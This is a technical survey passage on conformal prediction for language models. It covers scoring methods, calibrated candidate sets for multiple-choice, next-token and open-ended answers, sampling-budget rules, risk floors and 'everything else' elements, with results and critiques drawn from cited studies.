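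Ashby and colleagues expected methods without access to probabilities to produce larger sets, but these methods had smaller sets and lower coverage error on average. The comparison used shared data sets and fixed targets, but the models, sampling settings and calibration sizes differed, so it is weak evidence that sampling is better. It does suggest that a developer without access to probabilities need not expect much larger sets. For developers with full access to the model, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) derives the score from the model's internal representations and leaves the calibration unchanged.

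### Scores from a second model

A separate model can also do the scoring. A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct, and a reward model gives a rating r(x, y) that is higher for better answers. Reversing the sign turns the rating into a score:

s(x, y) = −r(x, y).

Unlike the correctness check, which can consult the reference answer, a verifier has to work on new prompts that have none. Its training data, like the answering model's, must exclude the calibration prompts.

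The scale of the ratings doesn't matter, but they have to be comparable between prompts. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which determines only the difference between two ratings. Adding 5 to every rating for one prompt would fit the pairs equally well. A reward model can therefore rank the answers to each prompt perfectly and still produce large sets under a single threshold. One possible fix is to subtract the average rating for the prompt. The bound still holds if the developer decides to do this before calibration.

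### Results on multiple-choice questions

In Kumar and colleagues' early experiments on LLaMA-13B, the sets were largest in subjects where the model was least accurate, such as formal logic and college chemistry, and smaller in easy ones such as marketing. Ashby and colleagues report average coverage of 92.3% and an average set size of 3.28 out of four options across the sixteen subjects. A random score with the same coverage would give an average set size of 3.69, so using the model's probabilities reduced the sets by less than half an option per question.

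Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, ran two newer models with 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The models were Qwen2.5, a general model, and Jais, which its developers adapted to Arabic. Each option's score was one minus its probability. Over 100 random splits of the data, average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, but the sets differed greatly. The results below use a 90% target after temperature scaling. The last column is calculated from the coverage and the share of sets that contain every option, and the last row gives the random score on four options.

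| | Accuracy | Options in the average set | Single-answer sets | Sets with every option | Coverage of sets that omit an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% | 70% |
| Random score | 25% | 90% | 0.4% | 66% | 71% |

On the Arabic questions, the sets from Jais are almost indistinguishable from those of a random score, although coverage was on target. The two collections differ in subject and difficulty, so the results do not isolate the effect of language. Temperature scaling removed at least 82% of the calibration error in every setting but hardly affected average set size. Qwen's English sets averaged 2.51 options with and without it. Scaling did reduce the share of sets with a single answer, from 30% to 23%, and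 the share with every option, from 33% to 25%.

Wang and colleagues compared scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 5,000 MMLU questions for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The sets from all the calibrated methods had 95.0% coverage, so their sizes are directly comparable.

| Score | Average size | Sets with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Regularized cumulative probability | 2.60 | 77.9% |
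| Top answer or all four | 2.63 | 54.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' combined score | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| Random score (calculated) | 3.80 | over 99% |

The third method returns the top answer if its probability is high enough and all four options otherwise. It is the best method if the only goal is to avoid sets with several answers. The combined score is designed to reduce the sum of the probability of returning more than one answer and λ times the average set size. For each question, it finds the number of top options that best balances a given reward for coverage against these two terms. An option's score is the smallest reward at which it enters the set. Compared with one minus probability, the combined score produced single answers about nine percentage points more often, but its sets were larger by 0.05 options on average. The larger sets are worthwhile if a person must resolve every set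 with several answers.

All of these models are small and much weaker than the best current ones. Ashby and colleagues found that 81% of the models in their survey were open, and none came from Anthropic. Stronger models should give smaller sets on the same questions, but the published averages do not indicate how much smaller.

### Reading the size of a set

Coverage alone mainly shows that calibration worked, because a random score also achieves it. Average size alone is equally uninformative, because a method can shrink its sets by covering less. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reports that one method averaged 1.02 answers per set with 77.8% coverage, while five others averaged between 1.81 and 1.84 with 81.1% coverage. At equal coverage, smaller sets indicate a better score, as *Unifying Conformal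 Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) notes. For multiple-choice questions, the average should also be compared with 1 − α times the number of options, which is the average size a random score gives.

The 90% coverage is an average over all sets and does not apply separately to those with a single answer. Mariya found that Qwen's single-answer sets were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. Sets with every option are always right, so the remaining sets can fall below 90% while the average stays at 90%. Kumar and colleagues found coverage close to 90% at every set size for most subjects, though Ashby and colleagues give 60% as the lowest figure for any size. Some subjects had as few as 50 test questions, so some set sizes will have been rare, and chance may explain part of that gap. Single-answer sets are still useful for sorting questions. In Kumar and colleagues'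 tests, the model's top answer was right much more often on questions with single-answer sets than on all questions.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, interpret an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to fit any label. This interpretation works when the score is one minus an option's probability, because the set is then empty when no option has a high enough probability. It doesn't work for the cumulative score, which can produce an empty set when the model is very confident.

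Empty sets also appear when a model is more accurate than the target requires. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly and the target is 90% coverage. Without ties, calibration lowers coverage to about 90%, so at least 7% of the sets must omit the model's top answer. If the score is one minus the answer's probability, those sets are empty, because every other answer scores no better than the top one. Returning the top answer to every question would give 97% coverage with no empty sets. Wang and colleagues, who used weaker models and a 95% target, found empty sets in fewer than 0.01% of cases for nearly all methods.

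### Sets of next tokens

The same calibration can produce a set of possible next tokens. The candidates are then the model's whole vocabulary, often tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They calibrated on 3,000 reading-comprehension questions, then used the cumulative score to predict the first token of the answer to 2,000 others. The sets included the correct token for 91.2% of these questions and contained 847 tokens on average.

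The sets were large because the system had to add hundreds of tokens with tiny probabilities to reach the calibrated threshold. That threshold was 98.47% of the probability, and the top 100 tokens held only 96.2% on average. The one-minus-probability score uses each token's own probability instead of a running total. With a probability cutoff of 1%, no set could contain more than 100 tokens, since their probabilities sum to at most one. Kotla and Kotla did not test that score.

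Their method shrinks the sets in two steps. The first removes control tokens and all tokens whose probability never exceeded 0.001% on 1,000 validation examples, which leaves 55,721 tokens. The second applies a temperature of 0.1, which concentrates probability on the top tokens. Removing tokens reduced the average set size from 847 to 142, and applying the temperature reduced it further to 4.3, with coverage of 89.7%.

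Kotla and Kotla prove that their method covers the true token with probability at least (1 − α)p, where p is the probability that the true token is among those they kept. They then take p to be 1, because the reduced vocabulary contained every true token in the validation examples. A thousand examples cannot establish that p is 1. Even if the examples had been fresh, it would remain plausible that the vocabulary omits the true token 0.3% of the time, and Kotla and Kotla had already used these examples to choose the tokens.

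This assumption is unnecessary, however. Removing a token is equivalent to giving it an infinitely bad score, and any score fixed in advance is valid. If calibration examples whose true token was removed get an infinite score, the usual coverage bound of 1 − α holds for the full vocabulary.

The temperature is a more serious problem. Kotla and Kotla chose it on the calibration set, which invalidates the exact guarantee. Some of their results are also inconsistent with a properly calibrated threshold. Coverage was 76.4% with the temperature alone, and 72.3% with both steps at a temperature of 0.05. They attribute the second failure to too much probability on the top token, but recalibrating the threshold after changing the temperature should restore coverage to about 90%, whatever the change does to the probabilities. With 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples, the standard deviation of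 the measured coverage is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a shortfall of 14 points. The 4.3-token average is therefore a measurement at one setting, without a guarantee. At a temperature of 0.2, they measured 90.2% coverage with 8.7 tokens, which is still a large reduction.

A set of next tokens is also not a set of answers. For "The capital of France is", their system returned "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", three of which only begin a longer phrase. Coverage of 90% for each token does not give 90% coverage for a whole answer. If the sets for ten successive tokens each had an independent 90% chance of containing the correct token, all ten would contain it only 35% of the time. Successive tokens in a text are also not exchangeable, so the guarantee for each token becomes approximate during generation. Ashby and colleagues note this about an early method that calibrated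 every step.

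## Sampling open-ended answers until the set is large enough

The threshold rule scores every candidate, which is easy with four options but impossible with free text, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 different ten-token answers. A numerical forecast can cover infinitely many values by giving the two ends of an interval. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that the set of all texts scoring below a threshold has no comparably compact description.

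The usual threshold does not guarantee coverage when applied to a few sampled answers. The proof relied on the set containing the correct answer whenever that answer's score was low enough, but a sampled set will miss the correct answer if the model never drew it, even if its score is excellent. Quach and colleagues therefore calibrate the sampling procedure. Their method, Conformal Language Modeling, draws answers one at a time and uses labelled prompts to set the rules for discarding answers and for stopping.

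### The sampling procedure

The procedure has a sampling budget and three thresholds, one each for quality, similarity and stopping. For each prompt, the system repeats these steps:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Estimate the answer's quality, and discard it if the estimate is below the quality threshold.
3. Compare the answer with those already in the set, and discard it if its similarity to any of them exceeds the similarity threshold.
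4. Otherwise, add the answer to the set.
5. Compute a confidence value for the whole set, and stop if it has reached the stopping threshold.

If the budget runs out first, the system returns whatever it has collected, which may be nothing.

The developer decides how to compute the three quantities. For quality, Quach and colleagues use the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length because longer texts have lower probabilities. For similarity, they use ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For the set's confidence, they compare three measures: the number of samples drawn, the highest quality in the set, and the sum of the qualities. The system stops as soon as it adds one sufficiently good answer if it uses the highest quality, but it can also stop after adding several mediocre answers if it uses the sum.

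Two of their chest X-rays illustrate the procedure when it stops based on the sum of the reports' qualities. The stopping threshold was 28.2 (this and the qualities below are in units of 10^−5). For the first X-ray, the first two reports had qualities of 1.45 and 1.98, so the system continued. It stopped after the third, which had a quality of 536. Only the third report passed the correctness check, so the set succeeded. For the second X-ray, the first four reports brought the sum to 25.5 and the fifth raised it to 72.4. None of the five passed, so the set failed. The target miscoverage in this demonstration was 70%, which allows many such failures.

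### Why the average success rate is not enough

If every draw had the same known chance of being correct, no calibration would be necessary. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the system keeps them all. The probability that k answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^k, so the system needs the smallest whole number k for which

(1 − p)^k ≤ α, or equivalently k ≥ log α / log(1 − p).

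With p = 0.3 and a target of 10%, six samples leave a miscoverage of 0.7^6, or 11.8%, and seven reduce it to 8.2%, so seven are enough. Quach and colleagues present this calculation as a toy example because nobody knows p for a new prompt.

Knowing the average of p across prompts is not enough either. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with p = 0.6, and half are hard, with p = 0.05. The average is 0.325, for which the formula gives six samples. But six samples almost always include a correct answer for an easy prompt and usually include none for a hard one.

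| Samples per prompt | Miscoverage predicted from the average p | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | True overall miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 37.0% |
| 20 | 0.04% | under 0.001% | 35.8% | 17.9% |
| 32 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 19.4% | 9.7% |

The target requires 32 samples per prompt, more than five times the number calculated from the average p. The error is always an underestimate because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards for k > 1, so when p varies between prompts, the average of the curve is higher than its value at the average p.

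*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives overall miscoverage as the average of (1 − p)^k over the distribution of p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 10% takes 9 samples and reaching 1% takes 99. If every prompt had p = 0.5, 4 samples would be enough for 10% and 7 for 1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same explanation for the slow improvement that researchers observe on benchmarks. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate falls only as a power law when enough problems have success rates near zero.

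Calibration avoids this mistake because it counts actual misses without estimating p. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a developer who tries six samples on each of 100 labelled prompts will find no correct answer for about 37 of them, and will reject that setting. The samples for one prompt may also depend on each other in any way, because the test requires independence only between prompts.

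### Calibrating the three thresholds together

The developer first draws the full budget of answers for each calibration prompt and runs the correctness check on them. They can then run the procedure on these stored answers with any combination of thresholds, without sampling more. For each combination, the number of prompts whose final set contains no correct answer gives a binomial p-value, as in *Learn then Test*.

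The three thresholds affect one another, so the developer cannot simply move each from lenient to strict. Suppose the sum of qualities must reach 1, and the model draws two wrong answers with qualities of 0.2 and 0.9 and then a correct one with 0.95. If the quality threshold is 0.1, the two wrong answers bring the sum to 1.1 and the system stops too early. If the threshold is 0.3, the system discards the first answer, continues sampling and finds the correct one. The stricter filter prevents a miss here, but it can cause one in other cases by discarding the only correct answer. The similarity filter can also discard a correct answer, since a correct X-ray report may differ from a wrong one only in the word "left".

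If each of the three thresholds can take 101 values, there are 1,030,301 combinations. With 500 calibration prompts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination passes the Bonferroni-corrected test only if it misses on at most 17 prompts, or 3.4%. A single combination fixed in advance could miss on up to 38 prompts and still pass, because it would need no correction.

Pareto testing, the method of *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, avoids most of this loss by splitting the calibration prompts into two parts. On the first part, the developer measures the miss rate and the cost of each combination and drops any that another combination beats on both. The remaining combinations form the Pareto frontier. The developer sorts them by miss rate, lowest first, and tests them in that order on the second part with fixed sequence testing, so each test can use the full δ.

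Suppose the developer uses 200 of the 500 prompts for the search and 300 for the tests. A combination can now pass with up to 21 misses in 300, or 7%, if every combination before it has passed. Splitting the data reduces precision somewhat, but much less than correcting for a million tests would.

Pareto testing can also save computation, because an optimizer can search for the frontier without trying every combination. In the original experiments on speeding up a text classifier, the full grid had 6,480 combinations. An optimizer that tried only 50 gave reasonable results, although the full grid did better at some targets.

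Among the combinations that pass, Quach and colleagues choose the one with the lowest average score. The score gives equal weight to the size of the set and the share of samples that the system drew after it already had a correct one. If the first correct sample is the second of eight, for instance, that share is 6/8. If no combination passes, the method returns no sets.

### The original experiments

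Quach and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on three tasks, with models that are now old and weak.

| Task | Model | Correctness check |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small, trained on X-rays | Same 14 medical labels as the radiologist's report, according to a second model |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters, trained on news | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 with a human summary |
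| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | LLaMA-13B, with 32 example questions in the prompt | Exact match, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

Each prompt allowed up to 20 samples. Each task had 100 trials, each with a new random split of the data. A trial used 10% of the data to find the Pareto frontier, 20% to run the tests and 70% to measure the results. With δ at 0.05, the average miss rate stayed at or below the target. This agrees with the theory but is only indirect evidence for it, because the guarantee limits how often a calibration set leads to a miss rate above the target, and the average does not show how often that happened.

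The stopping scores differed mainly in efficiency. On TriviaQA, the highest quality and the sum both produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those from counting samples without filtering. On the two tasks with longer texts, counting gave sets of competitive size. The highest quality wasted the fewest samples because it lets the system stop after a single strong answer. Counting samples while discarding some answers gave small sets but still wasted samples, because a count does not reflect how hard the prompt is for the model.

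For a news story about part of a boat found off Oregon, the system drew 19 summaries and kept 8. Calibration had turned off the quality filter for news in this demonstration, so the system discarded the other 11 only because they were too similar to summaries it had kept. Only the last of the 8 passed the correctness check, although it gave the same facts as the first in slightly different words.

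### Later tests

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) reran the method with GPT-4o mini, a budget of 25 samples and 100 trials. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the model found a correct answer within 25 samples for about 85% of problems. Coverage cannot exceed this share, a limit also derived in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, so miscoverage must be at least about 15%. But the method found no valid thresholds until the target reached 20%, and it did not find them in every trial until 25%. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the filters, which sometimes discard correct answers. The second tolerance, δ, also contributes, because a combination can pass only if its observed miss rate is somewhat below the target. On DS-1000,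 a set of programming tasks, the method found no valid thresholds at any target from 10% to 50%.

Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) applied the method to spatial puzzles in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*. Each puzzle describes where objects lie relative to one another, and the task is to work out how two of them are related. Llama 3.1 8B translated each puzzle into a logic program, which a separate solver ran. After calibration on 500 puzzles of one to five reasoning steps, accuracy was 80% on one-step puzzles, compared with 45% when the model answered once. It fell to 65% on five-step puzzles and 0.5% on fifteen-step puzzles, which were longer than any in the calibration set.

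The study does not show that the method controls the rate of wrong answers. Its correctness check tests only whether the solver can read the program, so the bound covers only how often a set has no readable program, and a readable program can still give the wrong relation. Kaur and colleagues report accuracy instead of miscoverage, and they chose the target level by its accuracy on a validation set. The comparison with a single answer is also uneven, because extra samples can raise accuracy without calibration.

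A second comparison in the study has a similar problem. Accuracy on five-step puzzles fell from 65% to 50% when only one-step puzzles were used for calibration, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that varied calibration data helps. However, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from puzzles with two and four steps to puzzles with one, so either change could have caused the drop.

### Other rules for how many answers to draw

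Shahrokhi and colleagues propose predicting the number of samples from the prompt alone. They train a small model to estimate p for each prompt, put the estimate into the toy formula, and use conformal calibration to correct the resulting prediction. The score for a calibration prompt is the number of samples beyond the prediction that it took to reach the first correct answer. They then add the k-th smallest score, with k chosen as in split conformal prediction, to the prediction for every new prompt. If the total exceeds the budget, the system abstains.

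With perfect estimates and a 10% target, this rule would draw 3 samples for the easy prompts in the earlier example. The hard ones would need 45, so with a budget of 25 the system would abstain on them. Selective abstention lets the method work at stricter targets than Conformal Language Modeling. At a target of about 10%, the better of the method's two versions returned a set with a correct answer for at least 45% of prompts on MATH, TriviaQA and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. But the guarantee treats an abstention as a set of all possible answers, and so as a success, while a user who receives no answer would count it as a miss. At targets of 30% and above, where abstentions are rare, the method and Conformal Language Modeling produced sets of similar size.

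Noorani and colleagues instead ask how to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts. They keep sampling a prompt as long as another draw would substantially lower the chance that the correct answer is still unseen. If one easy and one hard prompt from the earlier example share twelve samples, six each give an average miscoverage of 37.0%, while four for the easy prompt and eight for the hard one give 34.5%. A fifth sample on the easy prompt would lower its miscoverage by only 1.5 percentage points, while a ninth on the hard prompt would lower its miscoverage by 3.3 points. In practice p is unknown, so the system has to use the answers it has already drawn to estimate the gain from another draw.

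*SAFER* (2025) calibrates a single number of samples for all prompts. It chooses the smallest number for which an upper confidence bound on the miss rate is no higher than the target, and filters the candidates in a separate step. This is simpler to implement, but easy prompts receive as many samples as hard ones. *Thought calibration* (2025) applies *Learn then Test* to the related problem of deciding when a model can stop reasoning and give its answer.

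### Calibrating the distribution of a single answer

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the distribution from which the system draws its answer. In the experiments, the system samples 20 answers and removes those whose estimated reliability is below a calibrated threshold. It then either returns one of the remaining answers at random or abstains. Abstention starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. If five answers remain, they have a combined weight of 22.5%, so the system abstains with probability 10/32.5, or about 31%.

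The threshold limits the expected error of the single response the user receives, such as the probability that it contains a false claim. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on biographies and mathematics problems, this error stayed within the target. At strict targets, the mathematics answers were complete more often than those from Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which removes doubtful claims.

Despite its similar name, this guarantee does not bound a candidate set's miscoverage, because it does not count an abstention as an error, whereas an empty set always counts as a miss.

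## When none of the samples is correct

A selection rule can return only answers that the model has sampled. If none of the samples for a prompt passes the correctness check, every possible candidate set misses, whatever the score or threshold. The probability of this event is the *risk floor*:

risk floor = P(none of the K sampled answers is correct),

where K is the sampling budget. It is the miscoverage of a system that returns every sample, and no other way of selecting from the same samples can do better. If the floor is 15%, a target of 10% is infeasible.

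In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the floor is 17.9% with 20 samples. More samples lower it, but they don't help on prompts that the model can never answer. If 5% of prompts are of this kind, the floor can't fall below 5%, however many samples are drawn.

### Methods that assume a correct sample

Conformal Language Modeling counts a prompt without a correct sample as a miss, so if there are too many such prompts, it finds no valid thresholds. Some later methods instead assume that at least one sample is always correct. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) assumes this for each new prompt and requires it of every calibration prompt.

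They justify the assumption by exchangeability, arguing that if all N calibration prompts have a correct sample, a new prompt should lack one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). But a calibration set without failures is evidence of a low floor only if nobody removed the failures, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *SConU* that methods of this type remove them.

After the removal, the calibration prompts are comparable only with new prompts that also have a correct sample. The method covers at least 1 − α of those and none of the others, so with a floor of f the bound on miscoverage becomes

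f + (1 − f)α.

With a floor of 17.9% and a target of 10%, the upper bound on overall miscoverage is 26.1%. Actual miscoverage will be close to this bound if the calibration set is large and few scores tie, because the conformal threshold is then only slightly conservative.

In ConU's own tests on seven models and four data sets, coverage was always at least 99% when the miscoverage target was 1%. This is possible only if at least 99% of the test prompts had a correct answer among their ten samples. The tests therefore do not measure what happens when the assumption fails, and Wang, Duan and colleagues list as a limitation that they have no way to check it.

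A successor, *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024), also calibrates the number of samples. It records how many samples the model needed to produce a correct answer to each calibration prompt, and uses the k-th smallest of these numbers as the number of samples for new prompts. A second calibration then sets a threshold on how often an answer recurs. If the first step is allowed to fail with probability α and the second with probability β, the total probability of failure is at most α + β − αβ, or 19% when both are 10%.

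This removes the assumption for new prompts but still requires every calibration prompt to have a correct sample. The first step doesn't need that requirement, because a developer could record the number of draws as infinite for a prompt that the model never answers correctly. With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the budget would still be finite with up to nine such prompts. Removing these prompts instead makes the budget too small.

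*SConU* keeps every calibration prompt and derives a minimum target miscoverage rate from the share of prompts with no correct sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that below this minimum, valid coverage would require listing the entire output space for some prompts, which has no practical value.

### Estimating the floor from calibration prompts

Li and colleagues build their method around the same minimum, which they call the minimum risk level. The developer draws K answers for each of n calibration prompts and counts the prompts for which every answer fails the correctness check. If there are m such failures, the estimate is

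m/(n + 1).

The score combines the model's token-level uncertainty about an answer, the answer's average similarity to the other samples, and the number of samples that share its meaning. The developer then sets the threshold with the miss-counting rule from conformal risk control, which adds one to the number of misses to allow for the new prompt. The m prompts without a correct sample are misses at every threshold, so the number of misses never falls below m.

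Li and colleagues ran their tests on six data sets: CoQA, TriviaQA, SciQA, MedQA, MedMCQA and a collection of financial questions. They converted three of these from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated 20 answers per question. An answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference answer, as measured by a separate model, was at least 0.7. Each data set supplied 4,000 questions, which they split at random into calibration and test halves 100 times.

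When the target miscoverage rate was below the estimated floor, coverage usually fell short of the required level. When the target was above the floor, coverage was close to that level or higher. Relaxing the similarity requirement to 0.6 or 0.5 produced the same pattern. On TriviaQA, calibrating on 10% of the questions instead of half changed the results little. Changing the components of the score affected the size of the sets much more than their coverage.

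A larger sampling budget lowered the floor in every setting, with diminishing returns. A stricter correctness check raised the floor, because fewer samples counted as correct, and generally led to larger sets. It also widened the gap between the accuracy of the model's most likely answer and the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Loosening the check can therefore make a target feasible, but the bound then covers answers that match the reference less closely.

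### How reliable is the feasibility condition?

Li and colleagues state their guarantee for any target of at least m/(n + 1). But their threshold rule has a solution only if

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The difference comes from the new prompt, which may or may not be a failure. The paper describes replacing this unknown with 1, its largest value, but its formula for the floor uses 0. For targets between the two resulting floors, the theorem guarantees coverage at a threshold that does not exist.

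The gap is 1/(n + 1), or 1.96 percentage points for n = 50 and 0.05 points for n = 2,000, the size of the calibration sets in their main tests. The figures below are for the case where 10% of the calibration prompts are failures. The last row gives the highest floor compatible with the data at 95% confidence, calculated with the binomial method used earlier to certify thresholds.

| | n = 50, m = 5 | n = 2,000, m = 200 |
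|---|---|---|
| Minimum target in the theorem, m/(n + 1) | 9.80% | 9.995% |
| Minimum target for the rule, (m + 1)/(n + 1) | 11.76% | 10.045% |
| Upper confidence bound on the true floor | 19.9% | 11.2% |

A 10% target satisfies the theorem's condition in both columns, but the rule has no solution in either. The developer can raise the target to 10.05% with 2,000 prompts and hardly notice, but has to raise it to 11.8% with 50, which may matter to a user.

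Sampling error is a larger problem than this gap. Both minimums are estimates from one calibration set, and a lucky set can make an infeasible target look feasible. Suppose the true floor is 12% and the target is 10%. With 50 calibration prompts, the theorem's condition holds for 44% of calibration sets, and the rule finds a threshold for 27%. With 2,000 prompts, both figures are below 0.5%. Whenever the rule does find a threshold, the resulting system miscovers at least 12% of the time.

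The theorem therefore cannot hold for every calibration set that satisfies its condition. A weaker guarantee holds if the system abstains whenever the rule has no solution. Abstention then acts as one more threshold, with zero loss, so the proof of conformal risk control applies. It shows that the probability of finding a threshold and then returning a set with no correct answer is at most α. A developer who wants assurance about one system needs the stricter guarantee, which has a second tolerance, δ. At δ = 0.05, a developer who sees five failures among 50 prompts cannot certify any target below 19.9%.

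### Adding an "everything else" element

Noorani and colleagues make every target feasible by letting the set include an element called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model did not sample. A set for the Lincoln question might contain "Springfield", "Louisville" and "everything else". The set counts as covering if it lists a correct answer, or if it includes "everything else" and none of the samples is correct.

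A system could cover every prompt by always including "everything else", so the aim is to include it rarely. Noorani and colleagues base the decision on the *missing mass*, the probability that another draw would give an answer not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimator, a classical tool for estimating the probability of unseen species, gives this as

missing mass ≈ N₁/t,

where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of distinct answers that appeared exactly once. The reasoning is that any of the t draws could equally well have come last. The last draw is new if its answer appears nowhere else in the sample, and this is true of N₁ of the t draws.

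They also derive an estimator for the change in missing mass from one more draw:

change ≈ −2N₂/t²,

where N₂ is the number of distinct answers that appeared exactly twice. In the earlier ten samples for the Lincoln question, one wording appeared once and another twice. The estimated missing mass is 1/10, and another draw would lower it by about 2/100. If the system groups the samples by meaning, only Springfield (four) and Hodgenville (six) remain, and both estimates are zero. The grouping therefore affects the result considerably. Noorani and colleagues use a language model to decide which answers mean the same thing.

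The second estimator gives the expected reduction used in the earlier rule for dividing queries between prompts. Sampling should stop when this reduction falls below a cutoff chosen to keep the average number of queries within the budget. The printed algorithm reverses the inequality, so it would stop when the reduction is large. The rule also needs a minimum number of draws, because the estimate is zero after one draw, when no answer can have appeared twice.

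The score uses the first estimator. A sampled answer scores one minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" scores two minus the estimated missing mass. Ordinary conformal calibration then sets the threshold. Sampled answers score at most 1 and "everything else" scores at least 1, so as the threshold rises, the system adds all the sampled answers before it adds "everything else" to any set. Apart from ties, the threshold exceeds 1 exactly when (m + 1)/(n + 1) is greater than α. The system therefore starts to use "everything else" at the point where Li and colleagues' rule no longer has a solution.

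Noorani and colleagues derive both rules assuming that the model samples answers with their true probabilities. Real models don't, but the coverage guarantee still holds because calibration uses the correct answers. But the sets may become uninformative. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated missing mass is zero, and the calibration score for that prompt is 2, the worst possible. If clearly more than a fraction α of the calibration prompts are like this, the threshold is also 2, and every set contains "everything else".

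### Results with the missing-mass method

The tests used Llama 3 8B on 250 questions about geometric shapes and 250 about dates, and Mixtral 8x7B on 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Conformal Language Modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, a later method that filters the samples in stages. They added "everything else" to the output of both earlier methods and matched the average number of queries across all three. Each cell in the table gives measured coverage, followed by the share of sets that contained "everything else".

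| Task and target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | 58%, 40% | 68%, 38% | 61%, 7% |
| Dates, 70% | 68%, 32% | 78%, 51% | 71%, 25% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 93%, 70% | 93%, 61% | 95%, 16% |

The missing-mass method included "everything else" in its sets much less often than the other two methods, which were not designed to use it. But its sets list more answers, as Noorani and colleagues note. The advantage also shrinks at stricter coverage targets. For shapes at 90% coverage, 76% of the method's sets contained "everything else", compared with 77% for Conformal Language Modeling.

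Sets with this element always cover, so all the misses occur in the other sets. The miscoverage of those sets can be calculated from the published averages, as shown below for the questions about shapes.

| Target coverage | Measured coverage | Sets with "everything else" | Miscoverage of the other sets (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 61% | 7% | 42% |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 38% |
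| 80% | 81% | 52% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 42% |

Between the 60% and 90% targets, coverage rose almost entirely because more sets contained "everything else". The sets without it did not become more reliable. The comparison is not exact because the number of queries varied between rows, but it suggests that the estimated missing mass did little to identify the prompts for which the model had found no correct answer. The results were better on GSM8K, where miscoverage of the sets without "everything else" fell from 11% at a 90% target to about 6% at 95%.

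### What can be proved about unseen answers

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, study a similar problem in classification, where a new example may have a label that never appeared in the labelled data. For instance, a face-recognition system may be given a photo of a stranger. They prove that ordinary conformal sets, which contain only known labels, can lose coverage equal to the probability of a new label. If half of all new examples have new labels, coverage cannot exceed 50%, even with a target of 90%.

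Their remedy is a "joker" that represents all unseen labels, with a test for when the system can safely leave it out. If M₁ labels appear exactly once among n labelled examples, the p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new is

(M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

If the next label is new, it is one of M₁ + 1 labels that appear exactly once among all n + 1 examples. Exchangeability makes each example equally likely to be last, which gives the formula. With 100 examples and four labels that appear once, the p-value is 5/101, just under 5%, so a test at the 5% level leaves out the joker. Xie and colleagues prove that no other deterministic test based only on label frequencies can give a smaller p-value and still be valid for every exchangeable distribution.

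The test limits the joint probability that the label is new and the system leaves out the joker. It does not show that a particular label has a 95% chance of being known. To build a complete set, the user divides the allowed error rate α among this test, an optional test in the other direction, and the ordinary conformal set. Overall coverage is then at least 1 − α, assuming only exchangeability.

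This result does not carry over directly to answers sampled for a single prompt. The labels in Xie and colleagues' data all come from one exchangeable source, whereas a language model generates the sampled answers but not the correct one. Treating the correct answer as one more sample would require the model to sample answers with their true probabilities, as in Noorani and colleagues' derivation.

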